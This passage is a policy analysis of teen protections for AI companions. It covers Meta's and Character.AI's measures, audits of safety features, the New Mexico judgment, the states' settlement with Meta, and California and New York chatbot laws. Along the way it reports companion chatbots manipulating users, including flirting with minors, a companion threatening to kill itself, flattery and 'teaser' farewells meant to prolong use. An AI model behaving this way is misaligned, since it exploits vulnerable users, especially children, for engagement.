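In October 2026 Meta released Waddle World, an app in which users hatch a virtual pet that remembers what they tell it. Social Media Today's *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (2026) reports that the app was available only in the Philippines and that it collects data such as users' location and contact details. Meta advertises the app as having "no streaks to protect". Streaks are a well-known way of bringing children back to an app, but the pet's memory and need for care could still do so, as the Tamagotchi's need for feeding did.

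### Costs, defaults and timing

The companies haven't published what these measures cost them, so the third column of the table is a judgement based on how each measure works.

| Measure | On by default? | Likely cost in engagement | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's linked parent accounts, September 2025 | No | Low | The Raine family had sued a week before the announcement |
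| Meta's 13+ limits for AI, October 2025 | Yes | Moderate if romance was popular | Two months after Reuters published the content standards |
| OpenAI's training on emotional reliance, October 2025 | Yes | Possibly high | Two months after the Raine lawsuit |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat, November 2025 | Yes | High | Announced a day after a US Senate bill to bar minors from companions |
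| Meta's pause of AI characters, January 2026 | Yes | Moderate, as the assistant stayed | Days before trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico |
| Meta's topic lists, April and October 2026 | No | Very low | After Meta lost in New Mexico; after its settlement with the states |
| Meta's self-harm alerts, July 2026 | Only for supervised teenagers | Very low | About a month before the states' trial |
| Meta's Limited Content for AI, July 2026 | No | Low | About a month before the states' trial |

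Some of this timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence. SRN News noted that Meta announced the January pause the week before the Los Angeles trial, and The American Bazaar's *Meta lets parents track teens' AI chats across Facebook, Instagram* (2026) called the changes more of a "strategic shift" than a routine update. Golin told Ortutay in October 2025 that Meta's announcements that week were partly about "forestalling legislation".

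But Meta faces thousands of lawsuits, so almost anything it announces will come shortly before some hearing. Software also takes months to build, so a company can rush out an announcement before a trial more easily than a working alert system. Of the changes, the pause is the most likely to have been made with the trials in mind, since Meta could withdraw the characters without first finishing anything new.

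If outside pressure did produce these measures, they may not outlast it. A company can end a voluntary pause with a blog post.

### Tests of the safeguards

*Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) collected 352 press releases and blog posts about safety that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024, or more than one a week. The number of announcements doesn't show whether the features work.

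The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 of these features on the same four companies' apps. The tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The researchers set up accounts as children and as adults. A feature passed if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it.

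Only 35 of the child safety features tested passed. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. On Snapchat, for example, an adult test account could find and message a child's account. When a tester began to type "eating disorder" on Instagram, the search bar suggested misspellings that could get past the filter.

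The companies dispute the results, and some of their objections have merit. The researchers counted nine features as missing because they couldn't trigger them, and Meta replied that the tests may not have included anything that should have triggered them. Northeastern Global News puts the number of broken features at 34, which leaves eight others that were presumably just hard to find. If all nine missing features worked, 44 of the 86 would pass, which would raise the share from 41% to 51%, still a poor result for protections that companies advertise to parents.

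An earlier review, Molly Rose Foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children*, was harsher. It reports that 64% of the tools were ineffective and only 17% worked as Meta described. Academics from the same two universities took part in that review, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

The 2026 audit left out parental controls, and news accounts of it mention no tests of chatbots, so it is indirect evidence about the safeguards for AI companions. It gives a reason to doubt a company's description of a new safeguard until somebody has tested it. Nobody outside Meta has published a test of the topic lists or the self-harm alerts.

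Meta itself has tested chatbots on a much larger scale. In June 2026, WIRED revealed a project called Cannes, in which hundreds of contractors created accounts with under-18 birth dates on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. They sent prompts about subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and drugs and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that the rival companies didn't know about the testing, that the project was still active in April 2026 and that Meta called it routine safety work.

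Comparing products is routine, and advocacy groups also use fake accounts. Knowing how rivals' chatbots respond to a suicidal teenager could help Meta improve its own chatbot's replies. The public would benefit more if Meta released the results along with its own chatbot's score on the same prompts. The project also makes it hard for a large company to claim that thorough testing with teenagers' accounts is impractical.

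### Proposed standards

In April 2025, Common Sense Media proposed that nobody under 18 use social AI companions and that developers do more to check ages than ask for a birth date. It also wanted reviewers to look for emotional manipulation and dependency as well as dangerous topics. Character.AI's ban roughly meets the first two proposals. The third has had less effect, and most of the measures in the table restrict topics or inform parents.

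Under the Cybersafety Research Center's standard, any safety feature should be on by default or easy to activate, withstand normal teenage behaviour and demonstrably protect against harm. A break reminder meets the first requirement but probably not the second if teenagers can dismiss it with a swipe. A topic list that parents must turn on may not meet the first, because it is off by default.

OpenAI published its own proposal, the Teen Safety Blueprint, in November 2025. Like Common Sense Media, OpenAI favours stronger age checks, but it would let teenagers use a chatbot under different rules, while Common Sense Media would keep them off companions completely. The two positions conflict only when teenagers use a general assistant as a companion, as some do.

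LSE notes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have been moving away from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. The record is more mixed for AI companions, because the biggest changes at Meta and Character.AI apply to every teenager the companies can identify.

### Where teenagers go after a ban

Companies often argue that strict limits push teenagers towards less safe apps. Meta (2026) made a similar point in August, when it said that its new time limits would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Meta was talking about social apps, but the argument applies equally to companions. Rival companions had weak age limits, as Common Sense Media's tests had shown, so a 16-year-old who lost access to Character.AI in November 2025 could switch to one of them.

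It is not known how many teenagers moved to rival apps after Character.AI's ban. Under-18 use fell after the company's earlier restrictions, but those teenagers may have switched apps, claimed to be adults or found something else to do. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* shows that teenagers missed the characters after the ban, but does not cover where they went next. Rival apps could help fill this gap by publishing how many new users they gained in the month of the ban and how old those users seemed to be.

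Even if many teenagers do switch, a ban can still reduce harm overall. It backfires only if the share who move, multiplied by how many times riskier the new app is, comes to more than one. If 30% move to an app that is twice as risky, total harm falls by 40%. If 40% move to one that is three times as risky, it rises by 20%. (This assumes that those who don't move are no longer at risk from companions, and that those who do are no more vulnerable than the rest.)

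That last assumption is doubtful, because the most attached teenagers are the most likely to look for a replacement. They may also suffer most from the loss. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned before the ban that some could be at risk of self-harm or suicide when their companions disappeared, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Character.AI had consulted experts and offered users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. The company gave them 27 days between the announcement and the last chat.

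## The New Mexico judgment and the states' settlement with Meta

Meta needs a court's permission to drop a safeguard that a judge has ordered, but not one it adopted voluntarily. In August 2026, it became subject to two sets of court-enforced duties towards teenagers. A New Mexico judge imposed the first after a trial, and his order bans romantic conversations between chatbots and minors. Meta accepted the second three weeks later to settle with most of the other states. The settlement limits how long teenagers can scroll but seems to let them talk to Meta AI for as long as they like.

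### From verdict to public nuisance

In the first of the New Mexico case's two phases, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its apps. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the apps because they weren't properly informed, or who would have stayed away if they had been. In March 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations and chose the highest penalty, $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

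In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop its emissions but shouldn't close it down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison in his ruling of 6 August but used it against Meta. He treated the apps as the factory, the posts and ads as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this theory of liability the first of its kind.

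Engagement is central to the ruling. The First Judicial District Court found that the features Meta designed for engagement harm teenagers. The judge called more anxiety, depression and lost sleep a "highly probable result" of those features. He cited an internal presentation from August 2022 in which 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used the app at hours when most people are asleep.

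Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred an expert for the state, who estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. That estimate relies partly on a 2023 survey, and the expert could adjust only for the other influences the survey had recorded. It also covers social media in general and doesn't measure the effect of chatbots.

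Arvind Narayanan, another of the state's experts, testified that Meta usually judged changes to its algorithms by very short experiments and could instead measure their long-term value to users. His point applies more directly to companions, since Meta's tests of its character models lasted a week and have the same weakness.

The state had asked for $3.7 billion in this phase, as Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. He cut the proposed programme from 15 years to five, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics and reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. The jury's penalties bring the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

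### The order on chatbots

At trial, Meta argued at length that teenagers work hard to get around its age checks and other safeguards. But Biedscheid wrote that the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers and others weren't using its chatbots as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected some users to misuse chatbots in ways that hurt themselves or others.

He required Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The first requirement covers a gap that Meta left in 2024, when its limits for teenagers concentrated on explicit content and did not rule out romance.

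The word "prevent" makes the first duty demanding. Meta already has a rule against romantic conversations with teenagers, but under this order a rule isn't enough if the chatbot flirts with a 15-year-old anyway. Biedscheid also didn't limit the duty to users whom Meta knows or estimates to be minors, although he limited his rule on notifications that way. Read literally, the order protects a 15-year-old who registered as 19. No company could comply perfectly, so a court may have to decide how many failures amount to a breach.

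The rule for adults may be too broad. A woman who tells Meta AI about the abuse she suffered at 14 is discussing a sexualised interaction with a minor, and a father who asks for advice about his daughter's first boyfriend arguably is too. Biedscheid presumably didn't mean to stop either of them, but Meta could comply most easily by making its chatbot refuse the whole subject.

Neither duty deals with emotional dependence. A chatbot in New Mexico may still tell a 13-year-old that it missed her, bring up something she said last month and end every message with a question, as long as it does so as a friend. The order also leaves out WhatsApp, because the app doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reason is sensible when the danger is an adult predator, but it makes less sense for Meta AI, which is available in WhatsApp and can flirt with teenagers without a recommendation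 algorithm. The separate Meta AI app may be outside the order too, since Biedscheid wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram.

Two of his general rules could restrict companions more than the chatbot rule does. One requires Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. It makes no exception for messages or AI, so time spent talking to Meta AI inside Instagram should count toward the limit. The limit averages three hours a day, but a teenager could still spend ten hours on the apps in a single day.

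Meta must also stop sending push notifications to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It may make exceptions for messages from "connected users" and for urgent alerts. An AI character hardly counts as a user, so if it writes first to a teenager at 11 p.m., it could perhaps still leave a message, but Meta shouldn't send a push notification for it.

### What the judge refused to order

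New Mexico also wanted changes to Meta's algorithms and blamed infinite scroll and autoplay for compulsive use. Biedscheid agreed that these features contribute to compulsive use but did not restrict them. He thought restrictions might violate the constitutional right to free speech and Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. The restrictions would also hurt Meta while its competitors carried on as before.

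He didn't discuss whether the same objections apply to chatbots. Section 230 should be a weaker defence for chatbots, because Meta's own model writes the replies. Free speech is a more likely ground for appeal, since the order restricts what a chatbot may talk about. Character.AI made a similar argument in the Garcia case, and the judge rejected it at an early stage of the case.

Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online, as KANW (2026) reported. His complaint applies to age checks. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the apps safe for adolescents, but he concluded that COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, prevented him from making Meta collect data from children, even to find out how old they are. He instead accepted measures that Meta had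 proposed, calling them "far from ideal or sufficient".

Meta's duties last five years from the date of the order. This period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so the company can't use up the five years by litigating, although the order doesn't specify which duties apply during the pause. DW reported in August that Meta had pledged to appeal. Biedscheid rejected the state's request for a monitor and ordered Meta to file a public progress report every June and December. The first is due on 31 December 2026 unless an appeal has paused the five-year period.

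### What Meta agreed to with the other states

The trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico and Florida are not on the list of states that joined.

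The main agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court issues as its own order and can enforce. State officials said it was awaiting approval when they announced it, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
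| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours a day on both combined |
| Night | No push notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | The same, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Pauses | No new duty | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Algorithms | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised interactions with minors | No specific duty |
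| Age checks | Try to build a model for detecting under-13s within two years | Tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart within a year, with limits on errors |
| Oversight | Reports to the court, no monitor | Independent auditor |
| Duration | Five years | Five years for the time limits, at least ten for most other changes |

The settlement's daily limit allows 60 hours in a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's monthly limit. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) calls the daily limit a "hard cap". But a parent can lift both the limit and the night block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Parents who are tired of arguing about the limit may well lift it. New Mexico's limit has no parental exception.

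California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that Meta would make the changes "within months", but the age checks have a deadline of one year. By then, Meta must be able to sort users into the three age groups and meet set accuracy thresholds. Meta will then have less freedom to choose a cut-off that suits its revenue.

Unlike Biedscheid, the states could release Meta from their own child-privacy claims. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* reports that they did so for the data Meta needs for a model that detects under-13s. Meta's duty to develop and test a prototype within a year depends on that release. The release doesn't bind the FTC, which also enforces COPPA, but the FTC said in early 2026 that it wouldn't act in some circumstances against companies that collect data to determine age.

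Better age checks could also protect teenagers from chatbots, though the settlement doesn't require this. If Meta also uses the new age estimates for its AI, fewer teenagers will get the adult version of Meta AI, which has fewer limits on romance.

### The auditor

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, who welcomes the outside check but expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust that the auditor is satisfied. The reports for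 New Mexico will be public, but Meta will write them itself.

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who testified in both cases, has a more basic objection. He told PBS for *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He wants someone independent to measure what young people experience, and requirements that Meta can meet only by improving the measured results. An auditor who checks only whether a time limit works wouldn't notice if the two hours it allows were as harmful as before.

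### Payments that depend on rivals

About $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if its competitors accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. Competitors can take on the restrictions by settling with the states, becoming subject to a law that imposes them, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour for ten years, and its night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

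Accounts differ on which rivals are involved and what they would have to pay. Bansal and Hendrix name TikTok, YouTube and Snap. News From The States mentions only TikTok and YouTube and says each would have to pay about $5.3 billion. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* says TikTok and YouTube would split one payment.

Within hours, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to join, even though it would pay more and lose more of teenagers' time if they did. The likely reason is competition. If only Instagram closes after two hours, teenagers can switch to TikTok, which sells ads to many of the same advertisers. Meta keeps its share of their attention if every app closes after an hour. Platformer reports that Meta has also threatened to end some safety features sooner if the others don't follow.

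Under the settlement, Meta can argue that the industry-wide condition no longer holds if a new app similar to the existing ones attracts at least five million teenagers who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. A companion app probably wouldn't qualify, because a private chat with a fictional character has little in common with TikTok. Teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could therefore move to companion apps in large numbers without affecting anyone's obligations.

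### Where AI chat falls

They may not even need to leave Instagram, because the time limits may not cover AI chat inside the app. The limits apply to a "Meta SMP", the agreement's term for the social media services it covers. The definition excludes direct messaging and other features that don't qualify as a new social platform, "regardless of" how they are integrated into the app. A separate definition of a new platform excludes products whose main function is AI chat.

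Together, these definitions seem to exempt conversations with Meta AI from the limits. Meta AI isn't a new platform, because its main function is AI chat, and a feature that isn't a new platform is exempt even if it is built into Instagram. A chat in the message list may also be exempt because messaging doesn't count towards the two-hour limit and stays available at night. Section II, which sets out Meta's duties, contains none specific to chatbots.

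Suppose a 15-year-old in Ohio spends 90 minutes on Instagram after school and half an hour on Facebook after dinner. The required pauses interrupt her, and the feeds close at 9 p.m., when she reaches her two-hour limit. At 11:30 she opens her messages and tells Meta AI about a fight with her best friend. They talk until 12:45. Under this reading of the settlement, Meta doesn't have to pause the chat, close it at midnight or count its 75 minutes toward her limit, so only two of her three and a quarter hours in Meta's apps count.

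A girl in New Mexico with the same habit would use up her 90 hours on the 28th day of the month. If the chatbot flirted with her, Meta would be violating a court order, while in Ohio the same behavior would break Meta's own rule.

The text could be read differently. An AI answer among Instagram's search results is harder to separate from the app than a chat in the message list, and the auditor or the judge might count it. Meta could also apply the limits to AI chat voluntarily. It already lets parents set a total time limit that includes time spent talking to AI, so it can evidently measure that time.

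Neither Meta nor the states appear to have said publicly whether AI chat counts under the settlement. The California and Colorado announcements list the terms without mentioning AI, but both are summaries, so the omission is weak evidence that it doesn't count. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). His remark fits the view that the states left chatbots for later, although he may have meant other companies' chatbots.

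Keeping messaging open makes sense because a girl stranded after a party at 1 a.m. should be able to reach her mother on Instagram. The case for exempting a chatbot is weaker, though a suicidal teenager awake at that hour may have nobody else to ask for a helpline number. Meta could keep the assistant available for such emergencies and still count ordinary conversations.

The exemption gives Meta a modest reason to promote AI chat to teenagers. A late conversation can't lead the girl in Ohio to more feed ads that evening, but a nightly habit may bring her back the next afternoon, when her two hours start again.

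The two remedies probably differ largely because of the cases' histories. The states sued in 2023, when Meta's chatbots were new, over features of Instagram and Facebook. New Mexico sued the same year but later added evidence about chatbots, which gave Biedscheid a basis for a rule on them. Still, the settlement specifically excludes AI chat, so the negotiators had evidently considered it.

### Whether the settlement is weaker

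Torrez told Fortune (2026) that he was encouraged to see his state's fight "translate into a nationwide settlement", but the article's title describes the settlement as weaker than what New Mexico won. Weiser, by contrast, says the terms go "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order".

Weiser is right about most of the terms. No court had ordered a night block, regular pauses or an auditor of this kind, and Biedscheid's reasoning shows why a court might not. He worried about free speech, Section 230, COPPA and the unfairness of restricting a single company. A company that settles can agree to terms a judge would hesitate to impose. But New Mexico got more on chatbots, and it also got a time limit that parents can't lift.

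Other critics focus on what both remedies leave in place. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law thinks it relies too much on parents and too little on changing the algorithms that keep children in the apps. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) replies that a settlement is a compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the compromise should treat an hour with a chatbot differently from an hour of videos.

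The states could still get chatbot rules without going back to trial. Under the settlement, if Meta agrees to stricter terms with one state, all the others get the same terms within 30 days. Bansal and Hendrix don't say whether a promise about AI would count as a stricter term. If it does, one attorney general could obtain a chatbot rule for every state in the settlement, so Meta would have a strong reason to refuse the first request.

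## Laws that limit emotional engagement with minors

From July 2027, a California law will require a teenager's late-night chat with Meta AI to stop after an hour unless a parent has changed the setting. The governor approved the law about two weeks after Meta signed a settlement with the states that seems to leave such chats unlimited.

Lawmakers have tried to require break reminders in chatbots, keep minors away from companions, ban particular designs and let families sue. Congress has not passed a law on companions, and the two strongest state laws take effect only in 2027.

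| Measure | What it does | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Reminders for known minors every three hours | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | In force |
| New York's Article 47 | Reminders for users of all ages | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California's AB 1064 | Would have kept minors from companions capable of certain harms | – | Vetoed in October 2025 |
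| Federal GUARD Act | Would ban companions for minors | Criminal penalties | On the Senate's calendar since May 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 | Design rules and default time limits | Up to $15,000 per affected child | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York's S9051B | Bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features | Up to $25,000 per violation | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Reminders and breaks

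California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the companion is an AI and to remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. For users of any age, the company must have a protocol that prevents content about suicide and refers people in danger to a crisis service.

New York's Article 47 requires crisis referrals and regular notices that the user is talking to an AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companies in November 2025 to remind them of the law, WSHU reports in *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

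Active users of Character.AI reportedly averaged between 80 and 120 minutes a day, so a typical user could chat every day and never see California's three-hour reminder.

There is little evidence on whether more frequent reminders would reduce use. The best comes from internal TikTok documents that became public through a lawsuit by Kentucky. NPR reported in October 2024 that a default prompt after 60 minutes had cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. TikTok is a feed, so the effect in a chat may differ. The effect of Character.AI's notices about time spent is hard to isolate because the company restricted romantic conversations around the same time.

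Telling users that a companion isn't human may not help much either. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat still frightened her.

California's new law, SB 1119, deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but the new protections don't start until 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives no special date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws. For the six months in between, California would require neither the reminder nor SB 243's safeguard against sexual images for minors. Companies can keep both voluntarily, and the legislature could still change the dates.

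### Whether the laws reach Meta AI

SB 243 covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

Meta AI probably falls under this definition. It will discuss a lonely weekend as readily as chemistry, so it isn't used only for productivity, and a user can return to the same thread day after day. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so it could apply even if Meta says it built an assistant and not a friend. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could cover business chatbots with a secondary social use. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New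 Wave of Chatbot Legislation* and expects continuing doubt about general-purpose products. "Sustaining a relationship" could mean remembering a user's name or something much closer.

New York's new law more clearly covers Meta AI. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", as Meta AI plainly does. A chatbot for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, and Meta AI can. The law also has no exception for WhatsApp, which the New Mexico order excluded. No court has applied the definition yet, and Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the coverage of general chatbots as unsettled, though it also reads the text broadly.

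New York's older Article 47 is much narrower. It applies to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Meta AI might not be covered if it asks about emotions only after the user brings them up.

The GUARD Act, as introduced, also defines the chatbots it covers by their design. It would ban minors from using chatbots designed to encourage friendship, companionship or similar interaction, which describes Meta's AI characters better than Meta AI. A narrow definition makes sense for a ban, since a broad one would also stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework help. Rules on design can cover more products because they let teenagers keep using the chatbots.

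Companies know that these definitions matter. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the New York bill covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The complaint is fair, because the definition was very broad, but a covered tutoring tool can stay on the market if it doesn't flatter pupils or pretend to be their friend.

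### Keeping minors out

US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with senators from both parties. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages. According to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), it would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2026) shows that on 11 May it reached the calendar of bills ready for debate.

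California came close to adopting a similar rule. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. The word "capable" made the rule hard to meet, because almost any language model can produce such a reply if someone tries hard enough. A cautious company might therefore have shut minors out altogether, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he feared this.

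Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026. Before the legislature produced one, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have rewritten SB 243 and required independent audits, but the sponsors halted it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature.

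SB 1119 came from the legislature instead, and the state senate passed the final version 39 to 0. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill. The company had less to lose by then. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that its teen accounts, introduced in August, already barred the chatbot from romantic chats and from claiming to have personal feelings.

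### How SB 243 lost its limit on engagement

SB 243 originally required more than reminders. An early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a duty to take reasonable steps against giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or after an inconsistent number of actions, as slot machines do. The duty also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

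The second part came closer to regulating the business model than anything California has since enacted. It could have covered Grok's relationship levels, messages meant to bring users back, and perhaps the replies of a chatbot trained to keep people writing. It was also very broad, since even a language tutor that suggests another lesson tomorrow encourages increased usage.

The rule was apparently still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it in July 2025. A later California Legislature analysis begins with the reminders instead, and the signed law does not limit rewards or engagement.

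Lawmakers also narrowed the reminder requirement. At first, the bill required a reminder for every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. A later version required it only where a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final version, the three-hour reminder covers only users the company knows to be minors.

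Lobbying may explain these cuts, but it isn't clear who asked for them. The record is more explicit for AB 1064, where the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) states that senate amendments removed provisions and covered products that had "raised opposition concerns". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, claims that big technology companies "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in one state after another that year. It made this claim while urging Hochul to sign New York's bill, so it is a campaigner's judgement and not a count.

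State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, reintroduced some of what had been cut from it a year later in SB 1119. The newer bill addresses several ways of encouraging use without banning encouragement in general.

### What California and New York prohibit

SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent listed behaviours towards children, along with default settings that only a parent can change. New York's law prohibits offering minors any of the 12 kinds of unsafe features it lists. The table shows how both laws apply to tactics that companions use to keep people talking.

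| Tactic | SB 1119 (California) | S9051B (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering personal matters | Off by default | Banned after 12 hours or in a new session |
| Push notifications | Off by default | No specific rule |
| Asking the user not to leave | Banned | Banned as an emotional appeal |
| Teasers after a goodbye | Arguably banned | Probably allowed |
| Claiming to have feelings | Banned | Banned |
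| Romance | Banned | Banned, like any claim to a personal relationship |
| Flattery | Banned if excessive | Banned |
| Purchases "necessary to maintain the relationship" | Banned | No specific rule |
| Streaks and levels | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Long use | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No limit |

Neither law clearly covers the teaser, in which a chatbot tells a user who is leaving that it has one more thing to say. This farewell tactic kept people longest in Julian De Freitas's experiments. California's ban on discouraging breaks might apply when the user is a child, but the company could argue that the chatbot was only making conversation. New York's law covers flattery, opinions and emotional appeals, and a teaser is none of these. Both laws apply more clearly to pleading and jealousy, which companies already had some commercial reason to avoid.

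New York also bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company may apparently still optimise for engagement as much as it likes if the guardrails hold. Meta's paper on its character models describes this combination, with training for engagement and separate filters for safety.

California regulates training indirectly. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, a company must assess the risks to children and take measures that reasonably reduce them. Meta released eight versions of its character models in eight months, and some would presumably have needed a new assessment. But emotional harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company applying this standard could overlook an unusually susceptible minority, like the 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams, Carroll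 and colleagues.

The two states also treat chatbot memory differently. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die and comes back on Tuesday to talk about football. In New York, using what he said about his mental health would be an unsafe feature, even just to ask whether he was safe. California exempts information needed for a child's safety, as well as preferences such as educational settings. California's version seems clearly better, partly because a girl with dyslexia shouldn't have to explain her condition again every evening to get readable answers.

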